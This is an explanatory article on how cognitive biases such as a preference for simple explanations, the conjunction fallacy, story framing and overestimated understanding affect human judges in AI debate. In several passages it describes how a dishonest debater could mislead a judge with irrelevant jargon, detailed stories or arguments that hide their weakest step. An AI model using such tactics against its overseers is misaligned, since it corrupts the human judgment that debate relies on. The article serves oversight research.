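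Training looks more promising. The longer version added nearly six minutes in total, whereas writing reasons added about a minute per question, so training would take less time for anyone who judges more than about six questions. Developers could build it from mistakes that occur in debates. The ice cube argument, for example, uses a word that changes its meaning halfway through, and judges could practise spotting that in other arguments before judging real debates. Nobody in these experiments judged a debate, so we can only guess how much training would help.

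If developers ask judges for written reasons, they should probably ask before the judge settles on a verdict. Even then, a judge can just repeat what one debater said. Asking the judge to answer the other side's main objection would be more useful.

An honest debater can also teach the judge the missing rule during the debate, by telling them to compare the total volume under water before and after the air escapes. This instruction is more specific to the question than any general course could be. But the dishonest debater can offer a rule too, and a judge who doesn't know the subject has to work out which debater to learn from.

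## Choices between simple and complex explanations

A judge who can't tell which debater to learn from may just pick the explanation with fewer parts. That isn't always a mistake, because simple explanations are often more probable, which makes a preference for simplicity hard to study. In a 1993 experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, people heard that Cheryl felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had caught a virus. But those three things are less likely to happen together than one pregnancy, so people may have preferred the pregnancy explanation only because it was more probable.

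### When one cause is more probable than two

Suppose a patient has two symptoms. Disease A always causes both, disease B always causes the first, disease C always causes the second, and nothing else causes either. The patient could have A, or B and C together. Both explanations fully account for the symptoms, so the better one is whichever is more common.

If 1% of people have A, 5% have B and 5% have C, and having B doesn't affect the chance of having C, the share of people with both B and C is

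0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

A single disease that affects 1% of people is four times as probable as a pair of diseases, B and C, that 0.25% of people have together. If B and C are independent and each affects 20% of people, 4% have both, and the pair is four times as probable as the single disease.

The multiplication works only if B and C are independent. If half the people with B also had C, 2.5% would have both even at the lower rates, and the pair would be the better explanation.

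### Diseases on planet Zorg

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) gave students a problem about invented diseases, so that they couldn't rely on medical knowledge. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, while Morad's disease and a Humel infection cause one each. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone as the most satisfying explanation. This was reasonable if they assumed all three were equally common.

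Lombrozo then told 144 other students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In another experiment, 108 students watched slides of aliens testing positive or negative instead of being given totals. The second column of the table shows the share of students who would choose the single disease if choices matched the odds.

| Odds, one disease to two | Share matching the odds | Chose one disease (written figures) | Chose one disease (slides) |
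|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

In the last row, about four in ten students chose the disease that caused both symptoms, even though only 7% of aliens had it and more than 80% had each of the one-symptom diseases.

Lombrozo estimates that students given written figures treated the single disease as about four times as probable as the figures implied (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). Two diseases therefore had to be roughly four times as probable as one before half the students would choose them. With slides, the bias was closer to a factor of two. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) gives the threshold as ten, but ten was the largest ratio Lombrozo tested, and most students chose two diseases at that ratio.

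The factor of four describes the group as a whole, so every student might have had a moderate bias, or some might have ignored the figures while others multiplied them correctly. Most students could do the multiplication, since 69% solved a separate problem that required it. Those students were hardly more likely than the rest to choose the two diseases.

Students chose the simple explanation much less often when Lombrozo did the multiplication for them. In the last experiment, 50 aliens had the single disease, and the rates of the other two diseases implied that about 73 aliens had both. When students had to work this out, 61% chose the single disease. When they were told the number was 73, only 17% did. When students were asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, 46% chose the single disease, which is not reliably different from 61%. These groups had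 only 18 to 24 students each, but the results suggest that people rely on simplicity mainly when they don't know how probable the complex explanation is.

Choosing the simple explanation may also change what people remember. After seeing the slides, students estimated how common each disease was. At odds of 1 to 10, those who had chosen the single disease thought that 29% of aliens had it, while those who had chosen two diseases thought 10% did. The difference was statistically significant when the students at 1 to 2 were included.

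### Counting unexplained causes

Lombrozo's first experiments measured simplicity by counting the causes in an explanation. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) compared this measure with counting only the causes that the explanation leaves unexplained.

Someone might be tired and losing weight because of insomnia and a poor appetite, both of which depression can cause. An explanation that includes depression has three causes, but only the depression is unexplained. An explanation in which the insomnia and the poor appetite arose separately has two causes, both unexplained. Which explanation is simpler depends on whether one counts all causes or only the unexplained ones.

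Given a choice like this between alien diseases, 83% of people preferred the explanation with three causes. In a comparison version, both explanations said that one disease produced the symptoms, but the longer one added that this disease came from another. Each explanation then had one unexplained cause, and nearly half of people (44%) chose the longer one. So people seem to care about the number of unexplained causes rather than the total number of causes.

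That experiment had only 36 participants, but the 291 participants in a second one showed the same pattern after seeing the test results of 120 aliens. When cases with two separate diseases were twice as common as cases with a shared cause, 69% of people still chose the shared cause. In a third experiment, some people chose an explanation before estimating how often they had seen each combination of diseases, and others chose afterwards. When the evidence didn't favour the shared cause, people who chose it before estimating overestimated the support for it the most. This suggests that committing to an explanation helps cause the error in memory.

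This preference may partly reflect sound reasoning. Chu and Tenenbaum describe a model of Pacer and Lombrozo's main results in which one form of the simplicity bias follows from probability alone. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that knowing about a shared cause helps people predict and prevent several effects at once. Consistent with this, they found a stronger preference when the shared cause produced its effects more reliably.

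An honest debater should therefore not lose much just because the true explanation has many steps, as long as the steps all trace back to one cause. In the ice cube debate, the honest side needs more steps, but they all follow from one principle about floating objects, so the judge doesn't have to accept more coincidences.

### Everyday explanations

People often rate explanations of real events more highly when they include more causes. Lim and Oppenheimer describe experiments by Zemla and colleagues (2017), who asked, for example, why China's population wasn't shrinking after 35 years of the one-child policy. One explanation was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural people. Another was that people were living longer and that wealthy couples could afford the fines. A third combined the two, and people rated it more highly than the separate explanations.

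Zemla and colleagues also collected explanations from Reddit and found that people rated the more complex ones higher. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* reports that an explanation also got higher ratings if readers thought its writer was an expert. Complex explanations might therefore get higher ratings partly because they sound as if an expert wrote them.

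These results don't contradict the Zorg results, because the tasks were different. Treda's symptoms were certain to appear whichever explanation was true, so a second disease didn't make them any more likely. A population trend can have many causes at once, and each one makes the trend less surprising. People rating a single explanation can also take its causes for granted and judge only whether they are enough to explain the trend. Each added cause makes an explanation more complete but also adds a claim that could be false.

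The preference for simple explanations also depends on how causes and effects are connected. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults. They strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two independent effects to explain, as on Zorg. They modestly preferred one cause when the alternative was two causes that jointly produced a single effect, and the preference reversed with another arrangement of causes.

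### Complex events and complex explanations

Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. In their short stories, such as one about a university having a great year, some people read one detail, such as a place in a national top twenty, and others read three. On a scale from 1 to 9, people expected a satisfying explanation to have a complexity of 4.95 after one detail and 5.59 after three. Mixing good news with bad, without changing the number of details, raised the rating by a similar amount, so the increase was not due only to longer text.

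Another 201 people wrote their own explanations. They wrote about 31 words for the three-detail stories and 26 for the one-detail stories, but named nearly the same number of causes. Lim and Oppenheimer then had 523 people rate some of these explanations. Each extra point of complexity, on a 10-point scale, raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for the three-detail stories and 0.24 for the one-detail stories.

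That last result supports only half of the proposal, which also predicts that people prefer simple explanations for simple events. Extra complexity made people more satisfied with explanations of simple events too. However, the explanations classed as complex also tended to develop their reasons in more depth, so people may have been more satisfied because those explanations were better.

Still, the expectation that an explanation will be as complex as the event could affect how people judge debates. An ice cube in a glass looks simple, so a judge may distrust an answer that needs a paragraph about volumes. The same judge may distrust a one-line answer about why a bank failed.

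### Simplicity and fit as opposing cues

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, offer an account that allows for both preferences. It starts from Bayes' theorem, which compares explanations S (simple) and C (complex) after some evidence E:

P(S | E) / P(C | E) = [P(S) / P(C)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | C)]

The first bracket compares how probable the explanations were before the evidence, and the second compares how well they predict it. Take an example about a plane crash. Suppose that a failed landing system has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and that a wing failure and an engine failure have the same probability each. Both failing independently has a probability of 1 in a million, so the landing system starts as the favourite by 1,000 to 1. But witnesses saw black smoke from the engine before the crash. If the two failures would certainly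 produce a crash with smoke, and a failed landing system would do so only once in 10,000 times, the odds become

1,000 × (1 / 10,000) = 0.1

and the complex explanation is now ten times as probable as the simple one.

Johnson and colleagues propose that people who can't do this calculation use two rules of thumb, treating simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. To test this, the researchers told people about elves with invented diseases that "can" cause certain symptoms. People favoured the elf with one disease over the elf with two when asked which they would be more likely to meet (d = 1.23), but favoured the elf with two when asked which would be more likely to develop both symptoms (d = 0.60).

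Nothing in the story justified the second answer. If each disease produces each of its symptoms 80% of the time, independently, each elf has a 64% chance of developing both symptoms.

Later experiments compared different kinds of topics, from ultraviolet waves to volleyball teamwork. The table uses a scale from −5 to 5, where negative numbers mean a preference for explanations with one cause and positive numbers a preference for two.

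| Subject | Which is more common? | Which fits better? | Best explanation, causes always work | Best explanation, causes sometimes fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | −1.11 | 0.10 | −2.76 | −2.15 |
| Biological | −0.90 | 0.29 | −2.59 | −2.15 |
| Artefacts | −0.75 | 0.75 | −2.32 | −1.81 |
| Social | 0.08 | 1.00 | −1.81 | −1.22 |

People had a weaker preference for explanations with one cause when the subject was social rather than physical, and when causes sometimes failed to produce their effects. But when they had to pick the best explanation, they favoured one cause in every row. This is odd for the social subjects, because neither rule of thumb favoured one cause there. Johnson and colleagues suspect that stating exact percentages in the last two columns made people rely less on complexity as a sign of fit. The account explains the direction of these differences better than their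 size.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

An explanation can also become more complex without adding any causes. Weisberg and colleagues showed in 2008 that people can be more satisfied with a psychological explanation when it includes irrelevant information about the brain. One of their items concerned the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to overestimate how many other people know a fact one knows. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some readers also learned that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which does not help explain why it occurs.

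*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original results. Novices, neuroscience students and experts all preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding a sentence about the brain made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, who thought it made the good ones worse. Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 people has since confirmed the effect, which is mild among laypeople.

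Väth and colleagues' own results are mixed. In one part, 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen each rated one version of the curse of knowledge item on a scale from −2 to 2. The brain sentence lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 but hardly changed the bad explanation's (−0.04 without it, 0.07 with it). In the other part, 430 people rated a wider range of items online. The brain sentence raised ratings among people with little expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise grew. A single item can evidently give a misleading picture, and in the online experiment ratings varied about as much between items as between good and bad explanations.

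The evidence that brain images make scientific claims more convincing is weaker than the evidence for text about the brain. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate an early finding that images had this effect. How persuasive people find neuroscience also depends on what they already believe. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had people read about a neuroscience study whose result either agreed or disagreed with their views. People found the neuroscience persuasive when they liked the result and criticised the same study when they didn't.

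Judges in a debate compare two explanations instead of rating one. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes an experiment by Weisberg and colleagues in which people did this. They generally picked the good explanation over the bad one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. A dishonest debater could therefore benefit from irrelevant technical detail, at least with a judge who doesn't know the field and an opponent who doesn't say that the detail is irrelevant. (Recorded AI debates give more direct evidence about jargon.)

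### When a complex truth is at a disadvantage

A true answer is at the clearest disadvantage when it involves two or more unrelated causes, the false answer involves only one, and nobody has worked out how often the causes occur together. Suppose a debate is about why a train crashed. The true answer is a wrong signal together with a tired driver, the false answer is a brake failure, and the evidence favours the true answer by 3 to 1. If judges overrate the single cause by a factor of four, as Lombrozo's students did with written figures, the odds become 4 to 3 in favour of brake failure, and about 57% of judges would choose the false answer. With the smaller factor of two from the slides, 60% would choose the true one. If the evidence favoured the true answer by 10 to 1, about 71% would choose it even with the larger bias.

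When students were told how many aliens on Zorg had both diseases, 83% chose the pair, although it was only about one and a half times as probable as the single disease. The honest debater may get some of the same benefit by multiplying the probabilities for the judge. The gain would probably be smaller, because the students had no reason to doubt the experimenter's figure, whereas the other debater can dispute any figure the honest one gives. The honest debater could also point to evidence that the simple answer can't explain, such as the smoke from the engine, which may be harder to dispute.

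A complex truth is at less of a disadvantage if its parts share one cause, or if the judge already expects a complicated answer, as people often do about social events. In such cases, an honest debater with a simple explanation may even be at a disadvantage. If a bank failed for one dull reason, a dishonest debater can offer four interesting ones, and the judge may find the longer list more satisfying.

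## Probability judgments about detailed stories

Four reasons for a bank's failure may be more satisfying than one, but it can't be more probable that all four are true than that any one of them is. For any claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

because the probability of B given A is at most 1. Psychologists call it the *conjunction fallacy* when people rate A and B together as more probable than A alone. A debater could exploit this error by adding details to a false answer.

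### Linda the bank teller

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and as a philosophy student she cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist. Of 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". So did 85% of 32 doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and decision theory.

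Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice that one statement included the other. To make this more obvious, they showed 142 students only those two statements, but 85% still chose the longer one. Training helped in a similar version, in which people rated the two statements on a scale. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

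Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to *representativeness*, or judging how probable something is by how well it matches a typical case. When other students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, 85% put feminists first, feminist bank tellers next and bank tellers last. The rankings by probability were almost identical. When Linda was described only as "a 31-year-old woman", nearly everyone followed the rule.

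In a version of the experiment that was much like a debate, Tversky and Kahneman gave 58 students two arguments and asked which was more convincing. The valid argument was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but some bank tellers aren't feminists. The invalid one was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Most of the students (65%) chose the invalid argument.

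The valid argument did better in a problem about dice. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and players win $25 if the sequence they choose turns up during 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65% of the students who played for real money chose the longer one, presumably because it has a larger share of green. Tversky and Kahneman then showed 88 other students an argument for each choice, and 76% endorsed the valid one, which was that a player could win with the shorter sequence and lose with the longer one, but never the other way round. An honest debater might likewise do better by describing a case in which the short claim is true and the detailed one is false than by stating the rule.

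### Details that supply a cause

A detail can also make a claim seem more probable by suggesting why it would be true. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second option can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the second option instead said that a different, unrelated man was over 55, only 29% made the error. The added detail was just as probable in both versions, so the link between age and heart attacks seems to have caused the additional errors.

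Experts made similar errors. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

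Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The invasion may have reminded people of a way a diplomatic crisis could happen that they would otherwise have overlooked. In that case, the mistake was to rate the suspension alone too low. But a debate judge is in much the same position as these forecasters, because the judge compares one side's detailed story with a different story from the other side and never sees the first story without its details.

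A motive can have the same effect as a cause. Another 171 students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by probability. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict, compared with 50% when it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police".

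Doctors made the error in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists which symptoms a patient with a blood clot in the lung would probably have. Such patients often have shortness of breath but rarely have partial paralysis. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91% of answers ranked the combination of a rare symptom and a common one as more probable than the rare symptom alone. Most of the doctors in a separate discussion group seemed surprised and dismayed to learn of their mistake.

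Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so these percentages don't show how often people make such errors in everyday life.

### Did people misread the question?

Critics have argued that many of these answers weren't errors, or that people wouldn't give them under more realistic conditions. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, examined what people take "probability" to mean, and Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, tested the effects of payment and discussion. The table shows how often people made the error in different versions of the Linda problem.

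| Version | Study | People | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of two statements | Tversky and Kahneman | 142 | 85% |
| "Bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | Tversky and Kahneman | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on | Tversky and Kahneman | 60 | 56% |
| Rank three statements by probability | Hertwig and Gigerenzer | 24 | 88% |
| The same, after rating how typical Linda is of each group | Hertwig and Gigerenzer | 22 | 59% |
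| Estimate how many of 200 such women fit each statement | Hertwig and Gigerenzer | 23 | 13% |
| Choose between two statements, no reward for accuracy | Charness and colleagues | 86 | 58% |
| The same, with $4 for the right answer | Charness and colleagues | 94 | 33% |
| The same, with $4 and discussion in groups of three | Charness and colleagues | 48 | 10% |

The "whether or not" wording was meant to stop people from reading "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist". Later researchers listed that reading as a separate option. According to *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* (2020), this made the error less frequent but still common.

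Hertwig and Gigerenzer focus on the word "probable", which in ordinary speech can also mean plausible or believable. If the question were only about the mathematics of probability, the description of Linda would be irrelevant, so people may look for a meaning that makes it relevant. To test this, they asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word to an imaginary foreigner. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. Another 20 students estimated how many women fitted each statement and then explained "frequency". All but one of their 55 explanations were mathematical, and none of these students made the error.

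This may mean that the students didn't make a mathematical mistake, but a debate judge who is supposed to decide which answer is true might likewise decide which story is more plausible. Misreading also can't explain all the errors. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* describes experiments in which people bet real money on future events, and most still made the error. In one experiment, the instructions explicitly said that the bet on two events paid only if both happened.

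Asking how many people fit a description has the largest effect of any change in wording, but it works less well when each participant sees only one description. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tested this in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about the answer, so they designed the experiments together and Mellers collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, or how many were both bank tellers and feminists. The table gives the average estimates when the combination was worded in a way Hertwig had proposed to avoid ambiguity.

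| Other categories that each student judged | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists |
|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| None | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Five, ranked before estimating | 14.3 | 22.8 |

The effect disappeared when students judged a single category and returned when they had others to compare it with. Kahneman had suspected that people analyse a combination more carefully when they see it alone, and that comparing it with other categories encourages them to judge by resemblance. If so, debates use the less favourable format, since the judge always has a rival answer to compare. In a similar experiment about a man called James, the effect appeared with five extra categories but not with one, so the result also depends on the materials.

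### Payment and discussion

Charness and colleagues found fewer errors than Tversky and Kahneman even without paying for accuracy, and the error rate fell further, from 58% to 33%, when they paid. But they told only the paid students that there was a correct answer. This hint may have led those students to treat the question as a logic problem, so it could explain part of the drop.

Discussion reduced the error rate too. Without payment for accuracy, it was 58% for people working alone, 48% for people in pairs and 26% for people in groups of three. If one person who saw the right answer always convinced the others, the rates should have been

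0.58² = 34% for pairs and 0.58³ = 20% for groups of three

So some students must have seen the right answer but failed to convince their partners, or let their partners talk them out of it. Nobody in these groups had to defend the wrong answer, whereas a dishonest debater does, so a judge may benefit less from a debate than these students did from talking to each other.

Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy isn't a serious concern for economics. Their conclusion seems reasonable when people can compare the two statements directly and discuss them, but it's less convincing for forecasts like those in Istanbul, where nobody saw both versions.

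### Noisy estimates or supported details

Another response accepts that the errors are real but denies that they come from judging by resemblance. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people estimate probabilities soundly but with random noise. In their model, a person recalls a sample of past cases, counts those that fit and misclassifies each case with probability d. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

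(1 − 2d) × P + d

Noise therefore raises low estimates and lowers high ones. In the first version of the model, the noise was the same for single events and combinations, so the fallacy could never occur more than half the time. It occurs more often than that in the Linda problem, so Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, assumed slightly more noise for combinations, because classifying a case as "A and B" takes two decisions instead of one.

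For example, suppose A has a true probability of 5% and A and B together have 4%. With noise of 0.05 for A and 0.09 for the combination, values that Costello and Watts fitted to an experiment with coloured shapes, the average estimates are

A: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 9.5%

A and B: 0.82 × 0.04 + 0.09 = 12.3%

The combination now seems more probable on average, although the person has used no rule of thumb about resemblance.

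The model reproduced error rates from an earlier experiment with ten stories to within about 4 percentage points on average. But this close fit came partly from trying every permissible probability for each combination. For the combination with the highest observed rate, 84%, the model produced only 66%. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, also point out that errors caused by noise would still be systematically biased. The cause would matter little for a debate judge if the detailed story still seemed too probable.

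The noise model does predict that a more probable detail should produce more errors. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, tested this against the idea that what matters is how strongly the evidence supports the detail. Evidence supports a claim, in their sense, if it makes the claim more probable than it was before. They told people that O. has a degree in violin performance and asked which of these was most probable:

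- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Almost everyone owns an umbrella, so owning one is more probable than giving music lessons, but a violin degree is evidence only for the lessons. Of the people who made the error, 83% chose the music lessons. In a similar problem about a Swiss person, 79% of the errors involved being able to ski and 21% involved having a driving licence. These results are strong evidence against the idea that people simply favour details that are likely to be true.

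Support may not fully explain the error, because music lessons are also more relevant than an umbrella to a conversation about a violinist. In *The conjunction fallacy*, Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023) made details more relevant without changing how probable or well supported they were, and the error became more common.

In the violin example, the evidence supports the music lessons but is irrelevant to the mountaineering. Similarly, a false answer in a debate can seem well supported because there is evidence for part of its story. Both sides may agree that air escapes from the melting ice cube and that the ice then sits lower in the water. These details fit the story that the water level rises, but they don't show that it does. The honest debater should therefore ask which part of the story the evidence supports.

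### Trials told as stories

Court cases are closer to debates than the Linda problem is, because jurors hear two sides and a lot of evidence. *Truth, Probability, and Evidence in Judicial Reasoning* (Cevolani and Crupi, 2022) discusses the conjunction fallacy as a pitfall for judges and other legal experts. According to Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's *story model*, the best-known psychological account of how jurors decide, jurors arrange the evidence into a story of what happened and why, then choose the verdict that best fits that story. They are more confident in a story that covers the evidence, is coherent and has no good alternative.

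In an experiment published in 1988, Pennington and Hastie had about 130 students listen to evidence from a murder trial in which the defendant claimed to have acted in self-defence. Everyone heard the same evidence, but in different orders. In story order, it followed the sequence of events. In witness order, it came one witness at a time, as in a real trial.

| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Guilty verdicts |
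|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

Changing the order moved the share of guilty verdicts by as much as 47 percentage points. With about 32 students in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 25 to 70 points, but even the low end is large.

The experiment doesn't show exactly why order matters. Evidence in story order may seem more coherent, but it's also easier to follow and remember. The experiment also doesn't show that stories make jurors less accurate, since the students' verdicts weren't checked against a known truth.

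When both sides used the same order, the verdicts were about the same whichever order it was. The effects of two equally skilled debaters might therefore cancel out, as long as both answers can be told equally well as stories. But a wrong answer can be easier to tell as a story. In "The air escapes, the ice sinks, the water rises", each event seems to cause the next. The correct answer depends on comparing two volumes, which is hard to turn into a story.

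### Five steps at 90%

A story can seem convincing because each part is believable, even when the whole is doubtful. Suppose an argument has five steps, each 90% likely to be true, and that the steps are independent. The probability that all five are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

With ten such steps, it falls to 0.35.

This applies to true arguments as well as false ones. A judge who hears a correct five-step proof and is 90% sure of each step should be only 59% sure that every step holds. If the judge then confirms three of the steps, only two uncertain ones remain, and the figure rises to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Debate can help because the opponent has a reason to point the judge to the weakest step, but this fails if the opponent can't find the flaw in a long argument.

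The 59% is also not the probability that the conclusion is true, since an argument with a bad step can still reach the right answer. If the conclusion would be true half the time when some step fails, its overall probability is

0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.80

Judges also shouldn't trust an argument just because it has fewer steps, since the number of steps depends partly on how much the debater spells out. The one-line argument that the water rises leaves out its worst assumption, that the total displacement goes up whenever the ice alone displaces more. If judges counted steps, an honest debater who stated every assumption would seem to have the riskier argument.

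People rarely discount long arguments enough. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier studies in which people generally overestimated the probability that several things were all true. One proposed explanation is that people roughly average the probabilities instead of multiplying them. The table shows how averaging would affect the judged probability of three arguments, assuming that the parts of each are independent.

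| Argument | All parts true | Average of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps, each 90% likely | 59% | 90% |
| Five details, each 60% likely | 8% | 60% |
| One claim, 55% likely | 55% | 55% |

A judge who averaged would still prefer the five strong steps to the five weak details, but by much less than the true probabilities justify. The judge would also prefer the five weak details to the single claim, although the claim is about seven times as likely to be true. Real people don't simply average, because they sometimes rate a combination as more likely than either of its parts.

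In the experiments on alien diseases, people preferred explanations with fewer causes, but here they favour longer descriptions. This is probably because a second, unrelated disease seems like an extra coincidence, while a motive or a fitting detail seems to tie the story together. A detailed falsehood may therefore work as well for a dishonest debater as a simple one, if its parts seem to explain each other. The honest debater then has to get the judge to consider how likely each part is and whether all of them need to be true.

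## How well people think they understand

A judge who wants to check each part of an argument has to notice which parts they don't yet understand. People often overestimate their understanding, especially of how things work, and realize this only when someone asks them to explain.

### Trying to explain a zipper

Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and named it the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describe the procedure.

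1. People learned to rate understanding from 1 to 7, using sample explanations of a crossbow that ranged from shallow to deep.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step account of how one of these works, with each step causing the next.
4. They rated their understanding of it again, then did the same for other items.

They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, before a final rating.

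People rated their understanding of devices lower after trying to write an explanation of how they work. Ratings fell little or not at all when the task was to state facts such as national capitals, retell the plot of a film, or describe a procedure such as cooking pasta. If general overconfidence were the cause, those ratings should have fallen too. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion for devices again in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

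*Effect of asking questions and providing knowledge on attitudes toward organic foods* reports that Rozenblit and Keil thought explanations were special partly because people rarely have to give them. Anyone who tries to name a capital finds out at once whether they can, but people can use zippers for decades without having to explain how one works. People also confuse different levels of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone pairing a phone with a speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want to know which button to press, not how radio waves carry sound. A debate judge who has often watched ice melt in drinks may similarly feel that they understand how melting affects the water level.

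Regression to the mean, a statistical explanation that Wilson mentions, can't easily account for the drop in average ratings for items that researchers chose in advance. Someone who happens to give an unusually high first rating will tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, but unusually low ratings should rise for the same reason.

The newer paper *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, people said they knew less about how snow forms. This is harder to fit with the original account, because writing about zippers can't have shown them gaps in their knowledge of snow. Perhaps a failed explanation makes people more modest in general. Wilson also found lower ratings for devices that people hadn't explained,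 and part of the drop remained a week later.

### Other people's understanding

Sloman and Rabb proposed in 2016 that people don't clearly separate what they understand from what others understand. On this *community-of-knowledge* account, people feel they understand how a toilet works partly because plumbers understand it.

Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) describes the four online experiments in the paper *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*. Participants read short descriptions of invented phenomena, such as a glowing rock, with no explanation of the cause. In the first experiment, 69 people rated their own understanding at an average of 2.42 out of 7 when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when they read that scientists did not. In the second, the average was 1.93 when scientists understood it and could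 share what they knew, 1.77 when the explanation was a government secret, and 1.63 when nobody understood it. The paper concludes that others' understanding increases people's sense of their own only when people seem to have access to the explanation.

These differences are small, and because the ratings are near the bottom of the scale, few participants can have thought they understood the glowing rock well. Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, tested whether the effect matters for decisions. They had 396 people read about a court hearing in which an expert had assessed a defendant's state of mind with an invented technique called Cognitive Intent Imaging. No version of the text explained how the technique worked, but half said that the expert understood it and could explain it, and half said the opposite.

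| Participants' rating | Expert understands | Expert does not |
|---|---|---|
| Own understanding of the technique (1 to 5) | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| Own ability to explain it (1 to 5) | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| Weight given to the technique (0 to 100) | 40 | 23 |
| Weight given to the expert's testimony (0 to 100) | 47 | 32 |

The results in the last two rows are reasonable, since an expert who doesn't understand a method shouldn't use it in court. Those in the first two are harder to defend, because the participants hadn't learned what the expert knew.

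This effect should appear in debate judges, because both debaters know more than the judge and are there to explain. The judge may mistake a debater's understanding for their own and, if that debater is the dishonest one, become confident in a false claim.

### Explaining a policy

If people hold strong opinions because they think they understand an issue, having to explain it should make them less extreme. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 198 Americans and six policies, including a flat tax and a trading system for carbon emissions. Each person explained in writing how two of the policies work. Their average rating of their own understanding then fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale.

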